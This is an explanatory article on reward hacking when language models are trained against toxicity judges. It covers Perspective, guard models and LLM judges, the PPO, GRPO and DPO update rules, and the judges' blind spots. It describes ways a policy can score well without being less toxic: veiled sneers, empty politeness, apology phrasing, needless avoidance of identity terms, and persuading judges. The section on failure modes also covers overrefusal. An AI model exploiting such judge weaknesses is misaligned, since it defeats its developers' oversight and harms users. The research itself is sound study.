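# Reward hacking of learned judges when training language models to be less toxic

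## How a judge's score is used to make chatbot replies less toxic

A chatbot is a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It picks each token at random, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of existing text. Much of that text comes from the web, so a model without further training sometimes writes insults and slurs. To reduce this, developers can filter the text before training, steer the model while it writes, or train it further. One common way to train it further uses another model, the judge, which reads each reply and returns a score. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a program to increase some number, then changes the chatbot so that its replies score better. The chatbot being trained is called the policy, and the number is called the reward.

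The judge's score is a proxy for whether people would find a reply offensive, which nobody can check by hand for millions of replies. A policy can raise the score by writing less offensive replies or by writing replies that the judge scores wrongly, and the training procedure cannot distinguish the two. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up without the improvement that its designers wanted it to measure.

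### What toxicity means

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that since 2017 has run Perspective API, a free service that scores short texts. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Because this definition concerns manner, it covers an insult that endangers nobody, such as "Your essay is garbage and so are you", but not polite instructions for making a nerve agent. The broader category of "harmful content" includes both. Hate speech is a separate category because it attacks people over characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, and it can do so in calm prose.

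Researchers often use toxicity scores to study hate speech, political incivility or the general safety of language models, without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern repeatedly in a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat findings about other categories as findings about toxicity. Many careful experiments on learned judges deal with dangerous requests or mathematics, and they bear on toxicity only by analogy.

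The definition also has problems. It assumes that toxic comments make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for labelling Jigsaw's training data required only one of the two. Perspective also scores a text without its context, so a jibe between old friends gets the same score as the same jibe aimed at a stranger. A judge can only be checked against human ratings, which vary with the rater and the setting.

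The meaning of the score is also vague. Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, on the artificial assumption that half of all texts are. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object or that the insult is severe. Reinforcement learning nonetheless optimises this number, and even small differences in it affect the reward.

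### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a toxicity classifier, usually a fairly small network trained on human-labeled comments to output the probability that a text is toxic. Examples include Perspective and the open classifiers that many researchers download and run themselves.

A preference-trained reward model learns from comparisons in which people see two or more replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. The score covers overall quality, so it combines politeness with accuracy, length and anything else that influenced the raters. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such a score as at best correlated with how well the chatbot serves its users.

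Guard models are language models trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Developers built them mainly as filters for finished chatbots, but they can also supply the reward during training, and Qwen3Guard's developers have tested this in a training experiment. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two guard models with openly available weights, take written rules as part of their input. Hartmann and colleagues observe that whoever writes the rules therefore decides what counts as an offence.

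The last kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that tells it what to look for. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a description of toxic language and a few worked examples, then asked it to identify the toxic parts of each text.

Cao and colleagues call this prompted model a "critic", a word that already had another meaning in reinforcement learning. In PPO, a training algorithm discussed below, the critic estimates how much reward is still to come while the policy is partway through a reply. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, uses the word in that sense. This estimator learns during training to predict whatever reward arrives and doesn't assess toxicity itself. Developers usually discard it after training. The system of Cao and colleagues contains both kinds of critic, and a method called Reinforcement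 Learning with Backtracking Feedback also uses "critic" for a language model that checks safety. Here "judge" always means the model that scores replies, and "value model" means the estimator inside PPO.

Any judge can make two kinds of error. A miss is a toxic reply that the judge passes as clean, such as a sneer that contains no slurs and makes sense only with background knowledge. A false alarm is a harmless reply that the judge marks as toxic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, for example, Perspective gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

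### From prompt to update

For example, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI language model, to be less toxic, using Perspective as the judge. Training repeated the same loop many times.

1. The program draws a batch of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that tend to lead GPT-2 into offensive text.
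2. The policy writes continuations of each prompt, at most 48 tokens long. It picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a mild continuation on one attempt and a vile one on the next.
3. The judge scores each continuation.
4. An update nudges the policy's internal weights so that tokens from high-scoring continuations become more likely in that context and tokens from low-scoring ones less likely.

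Learning depends on the randomness in the sampling step. The judge only scores the replies the policy writes and never provides a better one, so the policy can move towards a behaviour only after it has produced an example of it.

The judge's score can't be differentiated with respect to the chatbot's weights, because generating a reply involves picking tokens, and each pick is a discrete choice. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem. They find the direction in weight space that would make the sampled reply more probable, and multiply it by the reply's reward. Averaged over many samples, these steps move the weights towards higher expected reward. The methods need only the judge's score, so the judge can be a black box, even a web service.

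The judge usually stays fixed during training. Wu and colleagues update the policy and the value model but not the reward model, so any flaw in the reward model persists throughout training. The judge was also trained on different text from the text it scores. Perspective was trained on comments posted on online platforms, and Wu and colleagues point out that it had never been trained on the policy's own output. Some developers retrain the judge as the policy trains. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which concerns mathematical reasoning, describes a version in which the reward model is continually trained on the policy's latest samples, with 10% of older data mixed in.

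### The objective and its brake

Left to chase the score alone, a policy could drift into odd text that happens to please the judge. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point. With R(x, y) for the judge's reward for reply y to prompt x, π for the policy and π₀ for the model before this training, the objective is

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and sampled replies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

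In practice, Wu and colleagues apply the penalty token by token, subtracting β · log(π/π₀) from the reward at each step. Suppose the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the policy now gives it 0.20. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69, so the penalty for writing that token is 0.07 if β is 0.1 and 0.21 if β is 0.3. Over a whole reply, these penalties add up, on average, to β times the KL divergence.

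If training could find the exact optimum of this objective, each reply's probability would be its probability under the starting model times exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two replies are equally likely under the starting model and the judge gives one of them 0.4 more reward, that reply ends up about 4 times as likely as the other at β = 0.3 and about 55 times as likely at β = 0.1. Real runs do not reach that optimum, but the formula shows that the penalty limits how strongly the judge's scores affect the policy without correcting errors in those scores. A toxic reply that the judge passes gains by the same factor as a courteous reply with the same score.

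In their search over settings, Wu and colleagues found that a higher penalty weight β made the text more fluent but also more toxic. Some experimenters omit the penalty.

Since the objective is an average, it is also not very sensitive to rare but very toxic replies, and even with a perfect judge, a model with a good average score could still produce them occasionally. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports a small experiment with DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, in which the reward was a toxicity classifier's raw output for "non-toxic". Standard reinforcement learning reduced the probability of the worst outputs quickly at the start and then hardly at all. A method that searched for low-reward outputs reduced that probability much further, though all the methods finished with nearly the same average reward.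 The same classifier determined which outputs were worst, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have rated the text.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

The algorithms that carry out the update differ mainly in how they determine whether a reply was good. A raw reward of 0.9 is uninformative by itself, because nearly every reply to an innocuous prompt scores 0.9, but a reply to a nasty prompt rarely does. The algorithms therefore learn from the advantage, which is the difference between a reply's reward and the reward expected for that prompt.

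PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses the value model to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. If the reward turns out higher than predicted, PPO makes the tokens responsible more likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides a token's current probability by its probability when the reply was sampled, and once that ratio leaves a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, which the KL penalty is meant to limit.

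*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works without the value model. The policy generates several replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Any KL penalty goes directly into the training objective instead of the rewards.

For example, a judge might score a group of eight replies 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as a guard model with a safe-or-unsafe verdict would. If one reply passes, the average is 1/8. The squared deviations from it sum to 0.875. Dividing by seven (one less than the group size, as is usual for a sample) gives 0.125, whose square root, about 0.354, is the standard deviation. The reply that passed gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47, and the seven that failed get about −0.35 each. If seven replies pass, the standard deviation is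 the same but the average is 7/8, so each pass gets about 0.35 and the lone failure gets about −2.47.

| Replies that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a general formula for the value of a pass when a share q of the eight replies passes: √(7(1 − q) / (8q)). The judges in that study graded mathematics. On hard problems, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19% to 23% of answers early in training, so a pass was worth 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, so a pass was worth 0.7 to 0.8. The arithmetic is the same for toxicity. On a prompt that nearly always provokes abuse, training reinforces the rare passing reply very strongly, and just as strongly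 if the judge passed it by mistake.

When a judge returns a continuous score, dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Multiplying every reward in a group by a hundred doesn't change the advantages, so if eight perfectly civil replies have toxicity scores between 0.02 and 0.03, GRPO gives them advantages as large as it would for scores between 0.1 and 0.9. On such prompts the policy is learning from the judge's noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a proposal from the same year to drop the division. A single passing reply in a group of eight would then count 1.75 times as much as a pass in an evenly split group, instead of 2.65 times. But this would also weaken the signal from prompts on which success is rare, and the policy may have the most to learn from those.

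DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, rather than from a loop of writing and scoring new replies. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. The preferences can come from people or from a judge. In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison of training methods, DPO learns from pairs that the initial model wrote, whereas PPO and GRPO learn from what the current policy writes. If a judge picks the pairs for DPO, its mistakes about those pairs affect training, but it does not score the new habits that the policy develops. This seems to offer some protection, though how much is uncertain. Lambert notes that methods of this type are still prone to over-optimisation, meaning that quality by an outside measure eventually falls while the training measure keeps improving.

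### One minus the Perspective score

In detoxification, the reward is often simply one minus the toxicity score, so a continuation that Perspective scores at 0.40 gets a reward of 0.60. Wu and colleagues used this reward as their baseline, and Cao and colleagues used it as the main reward in their detoxification runs.

Other projects add a term to the reward for something besides toxicity. *Text Detoxification* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to rewrite toxic sentences. Its reward combines a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic with a measure of how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original. The task differs from chat, but it shows why the extra term is useful. With the classifier alone, the model could earn the full reward by replacing every toxic sentence with a harmless, unrelated one.

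A single score for a whole text does not show which sentence made it toxic, so the algorithm has to work that out over many samples. Wu and colleagues therefore called Perspective after every sentence. The reward for a sentence is the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it.

Suppose the running score starts at 0 for the empty text and is 0.10 after the first sentence, 0.55 after the second and 0.40 after the third. The first sentence earns 0 − 0.10 = −0.10, and the second earns 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45. The third lowers the score, so it earns 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15. The total is −0.40, the negative of the final score, because the intermediate scores cancel whatever their values.

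The same continuation would earn 0.60 under the whole-text reward. If training does not discount later rewards, the two schemes differ by exactly 1 for every text, so they rank all texts in the same order. With discounting, the cancelling is only approximate. Cao and colleagues cite 1999 work by Ng and colleagues, which showed that rewards of this form can shorten training without changing which policy is best.

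Sentence-level scoring should therefore help the policy learn the behaviour the judge scores best sooner, without changing which behaviour that is. If a text consists of three veiled sneers and Perspective scores it at 0.05 after each one, the total reward is −0.05, which encourages the policy to write more text like this. The +0.15 in the worked example is also ambiguous, because the third sentence would earn it whether it softened the insult or diluted it with bland filler.

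Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the highest toxicity score of the four, and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 for untrained GPT-2, 0.130 for the policy trained with the whole-text reward, and 0.081 for the policy trained with the sentence-level reward. The sentence-level reward barely reduced fluency. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to a larger model (lower is better), rose from 9.58 for the untrained model to 9.77 with the sentence-level reward, compared with 11.75 with the whole-text reward. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with the sentence-level reward.

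It is unclear how much of this result reflects toxicity itself and how much is specific to Perspective, because Perspective's scores were used as the reward, to select the checkpoint with the lowest toxicity on held-out prompts, and to produce the numbers above. The toxicity result was not checked with a judge that had played no part in the training reward. The policy was also an old model completing web text in snippets of at most 48 tokens, which is very different from a chatbot answering people.

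If the two reward schemes have the same best policy, faster learning within a fixed budget of 200,000 samples presumably explains a good part of the gap between their toxicity scores, 0.130 and 0.081. But the runs also used different KL weights, 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence-level one, because the researchers tuned each to reach similar fluency. They report that a higher weight leaves more toxicity, so the gap does not isolate the effect of scoring by sentence.

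Cao and colleagues take a different approach to the same problem, prompting GPT-3.5 to act as a "critic" that picks out toxic spans. The tokens in those spans receive an extra reward signal at half the weight of the Perspective reward. Because these extra rewards do not cancel out over the reply, they change its total reward and can change which replies score best. GPT-3.5's mistakes therefore enter the training target along with Perspective's. In the learning curves, which again used Perspective to measure toxicity, the combined reward did better than the Perspective reward alone. More surprisingly, so did the span signal by itself.

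According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. After that, researchers can still study saved scores, but they cannot extend these experiments by scoring new replies with the judge used to train these policies.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term "reward hacking". In its framework, the true reward captures what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward that training maximises. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some policy π′ scores higher than another policy π on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

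A pair of rewards is hackable if such a pair of policies exists, even if no training run finds them. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including randomising ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of the two is constant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" for this reason. Any useful toxicity judge is hackable in this formal sense, so it is more informative to study what a given training run does with the judge.

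A user might ask a chatbot for comments on a short story about two gay men, and three replies could each get a good score from the judge.

One reply sneeringly congratulates the user on being brave enough to show the story to anyone. It contains no rude words and the judge gives it a low toxicity score, but the user feels insulted. We call this error missed toxicity.

One reply is an example of empty politeness. It thanks the user for sharing and adds that every writer is on a journey. The judge correctly passes it, since nothing in it could offend anyone, but it doesn't help the user.

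Another reply gives sensible comments on plot and dialogue but never mentions that the characters are gay, although the story depends on it. During training, the judge had wrongly flagged sentences that named this identity, so the policy learned to avoid them, which we call needless avoidance. Reinforce-Detoxify, an earlier detoxification method, was designed to address this kind of harm by using a reward model trained to react less to mentions of social identities.

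Each of these problems takes different evidence to detect. A better toxicity judge or a human reader would detect the sneer. Even a perfect toxicity judge wouldn't flag the empty politeness, because it isn't toxic, so finding it requires some measure of usefulness. Needless avoidance is hard to see in any single reply, but it becomes visible when someone compares what the policy wrote about a subject before training with what it writes afterwards.

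Toxicity that the judge misses counts as reward hacking under every definition in use. People disagree about whether empty politeness and needless avoidance also count, mostly because they disagree about what belongs in the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house for an owner who values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would prefer the reverse, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. Leaving things out of a proxy can be harmless or do serious harm, depending on how much the omitted parts matter together.

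A toxicity judge does not measure usefulness, so whether a policy that answers every question with pleasantries is reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted only less toxicity, the proxy and true reward agree. If they wanted a chatbot that is both civil and helpful, the policy scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, which is the standard pattern of reward hacking. A similar distinction applies to a policy that needlessly avoids mentioning an identity. If only toxicity counts, a reply that names the identity and one that avoids it are equally good, and the formal definition does not treat a tie as a reversal. If usefulness or fair treatment also counts, the avoiding policy is worse.

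Hardly anyone who trains a chatbot wants it to be civil and nothing else, which favours the wider use of the term. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) takes that view: it counts as reward hacking any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, including cases in which the system optimises its objective exactly as specified. On the other side, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) contains a prompt for detecting reward hacking that describes it as manipulating the evaluation to appear successful instead of genuinely doing the task. A bland reply manipulates nothing. And a policy that gives up a harmless subject under repeated penalties looks less like a cheat than like a pupil with a bad teacher. (The same prompt also lists output that meets the success criteria without solving the underlying task, so even there much hangs on what one takes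 the task to be.)

A refusal by a finished chatbot is weak evidence that reinforcement learning exploited a judge, because refusals can have other causes. In 2023 several chatbots became known for refusing innocent requests. Lambert reproduces one in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process, meaning to stop a program, and gets a lecture on the ethics of harming living beings. This case involves supposed harmful content rather than toxicity, but it looks very much like a policy that has learned to refuse requests containing a certain word. Lambert thinks it inaccurate to blame the training method for such failures. The developers' guidelines for collecting data had set a balance between safety and other aims, and the instructions given to the deployed chatbot also played a part. Showing that the policy had exploited a judge would require the judge's scores for those replies and a record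 of how the policy behaved before reinforcement learning.

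## Mistakes that toxicity judges make

A judge makes mistakes even before any policy trains against it. Researchers measure these mistakes by comparing the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of texts with human labels. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the judge flags, so misses lower it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect judge scores 1.

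An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If half the texts in a test set are toxic, a judge that flags every text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. F1 also doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss toxic texts or flag non-toxic ones, and these errors have very different effects on a policy.

### Identity terms and dialect

The high toxicity score that Perspective once gave to "I am a gay man" can be traced to training data. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) examined the data used to train a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. A classifier that treats the word itself as a sign of toxicity makes few mistakes on such data, but many on text in which gay people describe their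 lives. When the researchers added harmless passages containing identity terms to the training data, the bias shrank without lowering the classifier's overall quality, which supports this explanation.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used sets of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to mark tweets as offensive if they were in African-American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. The human labels were part of the cause, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser list a narrow pool of annotators among the causes of bias in toxicity detectors.

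Biased labels are harder to deal with than uneven word counts. If the same annotators label the test set, a false alarm on a friendly tweet in African-American English counts as a correct answer and raises the judge's F1. Both studies tested fairly small classifiers and predate guard models, so they don't show how large these biases are in newer judges. A language model trained against a biased judge can learn to avoid harmless subjects and ways of speaking.

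### Toxicity without toxic words

"Well done, people from your village don't usually get this far" contains no rude words, and a reader needs some social knowledge to see the insult. Villate-Castillo and colleagues call this implicit toxicity. While building a reward for a dialogue model, they tested whether Perspective and ToxiGen HateBERT, an open classifier specialized in implicit toxicity, could detect it.

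Perspective reached an F1 of 0.92 on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, but only 0.58 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups. A judge that flagged everything in a balanced sample would get 0.67. ToxiGen is closer to hate speech than to toxicity as defined earlier, but it is a useful test because its hateful statements mostly avoid slurs.

The researchers also report that Perspective's accuracy on ToxiGen was 0.62. If exactly half of the sample was toxic, that accuracy and the F1 of 0.58 imply that Perspective missed a little under half of the toxic statements and flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. A classifier that gives too much weight to identity terms would be expected to produce such false alarms, since ToxiGen's harmless statements also mention demographic groups.

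ToxiGen HateBERT showed the opposite pattern, with an F1 of 0.88 on ToxiGen and 0.82 on the Jigsaw comments. Each classifier did best on data similar to its own training data. On a third set, unrelated to either classifier, their scores were close, at 0.83 for Perspective and 0.80 for HateBERT. A developer who saw only the scores on the third set would not know how differently the classifiers fail.

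Toxicity judges do worse on newer text. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can produce implicit toxicity that widely used classifiers usually miss.

### Toxicity that depends on the previous turn

"You're absolutely right" is friendly in reply to most messages but vile in reply to one saying that some group of people should not exist. A judge that scores only the reply, as Perspective does, can't distinguish the two cases.

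Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained a classifier, ToxDialogDefender, that reads the conversation history along with the reply. It reached an F1 of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.87 on held-out dialogues. It still had trouble with replies that agree with a toxic statement, though it was built partly to catch them. The researchers analyzed its mistakes by topic, sentence length and clusters of similar sentences, but found nothing that explained them.

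Their search for provocative prompts gives a rough idea of how often context matters. They fed 1.5 million posts from 4chan's political board to a fine-tuned version of BlenderBot, an open chatbot, and scored its replies. Perspective and HateBERT scored each reply alone, and ToxDialogDefender then scored those that had passed. Together, the three classifiers flagged the replies to 14.13% of the posts. ToxDialogDefender accounted for 4.64 percentage points of that, or about a third. Some of the flags were surely false alarms, and the researchers had selected the posts for their potential to provoke the chatbot, so the share in ordinary conversation could be much lower.

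Context may matter less than this suggests. In earlier work reviewed by Villate-Castillo and colleagues, when annotators saw the context, too few labels changed to make much difference to the data. Another study they cite found that context could increase both misses and false alarms on some data. But I expect chatbots to be a harder case than comment sections, because chatbots so often agree with the user.

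### RoBERTa and GPT-4o on the same replies

Two judges can also disagree about how much a model has improved. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adjusts a model's token probabilities while it writes, without reinforcement learning. The paper scores the results with a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and again with GPT-4o. Its benchmark, SafeEdit, consists of adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful content in general, so toxicity is only part of what the judges assessed. The table gives the average percentage of replies from Llama2-7b-chat that each judge passed as safe. DINM is an earlier method that edits the model's weights.

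| Version of the model | RoBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 42.9 |
| With DSCD | 65.9 | 45.7 |
| With DINM | 95.2 | 61.3 |
| With DINM and DSCD | 98.8 | 63.7 |

Both judges rank the four versions in the same order, but the best version improves on the original by 41 points according to RoBERTa and 21 according to GPT-4o. By RoBERTa's scores the problem is almost solved, while GPT-4o still flags more than a third of the replies.

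Dong and colleagues explain the gap by saying that RoBERTa only detects whether certain tokens from its training data appear in a reply, without capturing the reply's meaning. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and without human labels the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate. RoBERTa was also not consistently more lenient than GPT-4o on other benchmarks. For the original Llama2-7b-chat, RoBERTa passed 70% of replies on HarmfulQA and GPT-4o passed 96%, whereas on DangerousQA RoBERTa passed 94% and GPT-4o 40%. HateBERT's good result on ToxiGen also suggests that a small classifier can learn to detect more than slurs if its training data contain examples of implicit toxicity.

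The paper's figures also need some caution, because four rows of results for another model are the same under both judges to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The table above doesn't include those rows.

### Apologies and other surface features

Large language models understand text better than small classifiers, but they have their own weaknesses as judges. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how well eleven models from 2023 and 2024 judged which of two replies was safer. The 576 prompts covered toxicity, misinformation, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material, and the main results combine all five.

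In one test, the researchers paired each reply with a copy that differed only superficially. Some copies began with an apology. For example, one reply supplied ten tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, and its copy apologized and claimed that the chatbot could not respond before supplying the same ten tweets. The correct verdict was a tie. They measured the net win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost.

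Nine of the eleven judges favored the apology by at least 39 points. The apology's net win rate was 97% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 83% with GPT-4o. Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2%, while the smaller Command R disfavored the apology at −49%. The likely cause is that chatbots often apologize when they refuse an unsafe request, so apologies and safe replies tend to occur together in the judges' training data.

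In a more realistic test, which compared replies from two different models, adding the apology to one model's replies moved the win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two replies moved it by up to 29 points, which matters when a judge picks pairs for DPO but not when it scores one reply at a time. Making a reply longer without changing its meaning moved the win rate by less than 2.5 points. No judge showed a significant preference for replies with a made-up source, and several rated them lower.

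For toxicity in the narrow sense, an apology is a slightly awkward test, because "I'm sorry, but this essay is garbage" is arguably a little less rude than the same verdict without the apology. But the sentence inserted in this experiment announced a refusal that the reply didn't carry out, so a judge that rewards it is responding to the form of a safe reply.

Judges also changed some verdicts when the text stayed the same. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the same comparisons with the judges' randomness set to zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes. The overall win rates barely moved, so these changes were mostly noise on close calls.

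### Argument and pressure

A prompted judge can also respond to arguments about its verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested this on nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge first gave a verdict without pressure. Trivial changes, such as adding a random string to the instructions, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The researchers then disputed the verdict in conversations of up to ten turns. Their challenges ranged from mild doubt to arguments that a second language model adapted to the judge's answers.

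The table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts on ToxiGen, averaged over the nine models. On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two points counted as a change.

| Kind of pressure | Toxic or benign | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| Counterargument | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Claimed expert authority | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Invented consensus of reviewers | 25.1% | 19.3% |
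| Mixture of the above | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Adaptive persuasion by another model | 68.6% | 62.4% |

ToxiGen was among the more stable of the six datasets, but the models differed a lot. When choosing between two verdicts, Grok-4.1 kept 92% of its original verdicts across the different kinds of pressure if it reasoned before answering, and 57% if it did not.

Across the five datasets with correct labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under the milder kinds of pressure were away from the correct answer, as were 70% under adaptive persuasion. *Jagged Judges* attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to give in to the person they are talking to. But if a judge was right on 60% of items and then changed answers at random, 60% of its changes would also be away from the correct answer. The figures for mild pressure may therefore show only that the challenges contained little information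 about the correct answer. On ToxiGen with the five-point scale, however, 58% of the changes under invented consensus were corrections.

These rates overstate what happens with typical texts, because the researchers chose borderline items, 100 each from ToxiGen and the other safety sets. On an unfiltered sample from WildGuard, a dataset of harmful content, the share of verdicts that changed under the milder kinds of pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though adaptive persuasion worked about as well. The study also doesn't compare the judges with people, who can change their minds too when someone argues with them for ten turns.

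A judge that supplies rewards normally gives one verdict and receives no objections, so the 2% to 9% figure for trivial changes is the most directly relevant. A reply could still include a claim about its own merits, such as that several reviewers had found it respectful. *Jagged Judges* applied pressure in turns after the first verdict, so we can't tell from its results how well such a claim would work.

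Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure was the best predictor of an unstable verdict. On ToxiGen, the correlation between the size of the initial majority and how often verdicts later changed ranged from about −0.6 to −0.86. Some of the disputed items may have no clear answer.

### Disagreement about the standard

People disagree about which texts are safe, which makes it hard for guard models to sort texts into safe and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or on a platform's rules. To find such texts, the developers trained several models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made some models stricter than others. They gave the new label to texts on which the strict and permissive models disagreed.

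Anyone who needs a two-way verdict can then count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts to chatbots, an early version of the 4B model had an F1 of 66.2 out of 100 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of prompts, the same model did better in strict mode, scoring 90.9 compared with 75.3 in loose mode. Both results are from before distillation, a step in which a larger model helped to clean up the training labels.

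This can happen even when the guard model makes no mistakes. Suppose it labels ten prompts unsafe and ten controversial. If permissive annotators consider only the first ten unsafe, loose mode gets a perfect F1 of 100. Strict mode flags all twenty, which halves its precision and lowers its F1 to 67. If strict annotators consider all twenty unsafe, the same guard model output gives strict mode an F1 of 100 and loose mode 67.

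Choosing between the modes therefore means deciding what to allow. A homework helper for children and a tool for crime novelists could reasonably choose differently without either misreading the text. Even in the mode that suits ToxicChat, though, the early model scored well below 100, presumably in part because it made real errors, both missing toxic text and flagging harmless text.

The figures above are for prompts, whereas a judge used in training scores replies. The Qwen developers found less disagreement about replies, and the two modes of the same model version never differed by more than 7 points on the English reply benchmarks. They suggest that some datasets allow a borderline prompt as long as the reply is harmless, while others are meant to stop the conversation before there is a reply. Insults and offensive language are only part of one Qwen3Guard category, "unethical acts",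 so none of these scores measures Qwen3Guard's judgment of toxicity alone.

Reinforcement learning requires a reward for every reply, so developers must decide how to score controversial ones. The simplest reward that the Qwen team tried gave controversial replies zero, the same as unsafe ones.

### Why a good test score says little about training

A judge can agree with human labels for the wrong reasons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. High agreement on that dataset doesn't show whether a judge recognizes safe replies or just apologies. In their results, judges that agreed more with humans were not consistently more robust to superficial changes.

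If a judge treats apologies as a sign of safety, this may not matter much on a fixed test set, where apologies and safe replies occur together. During training, however, the policy shifts its text toward whatever the judge scores higher. The harm from a flaw then depends on how often the policy writes text that triggers it, which can't be measured on a test set collected beforehand.

Suppose a test set contains 100 toxic replies, of which 95 are open insults and 5 are veiled sneers. A judge that flags every open insult and misses every sneer has a recall of 95%. Training a policy against this judge penalizes open insults until the policy stops writing them. If the policy still writes the occasional sneer, the judge misses every toxic reply it produces, so the judge's recall is zero on the policy's own replies but still 95% on the original test set.

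## How training finds and enlarges a judge's mistakes

One wrong verdict from the judge has little effect on a policy, but reinforcement learning tends to make the same mistake recur. When the judge rates a veiled insult as non-toxic, the update can make similar replies slightly more likely. The policy then writes more of them, and the judge probably rates those as non-toxic too.

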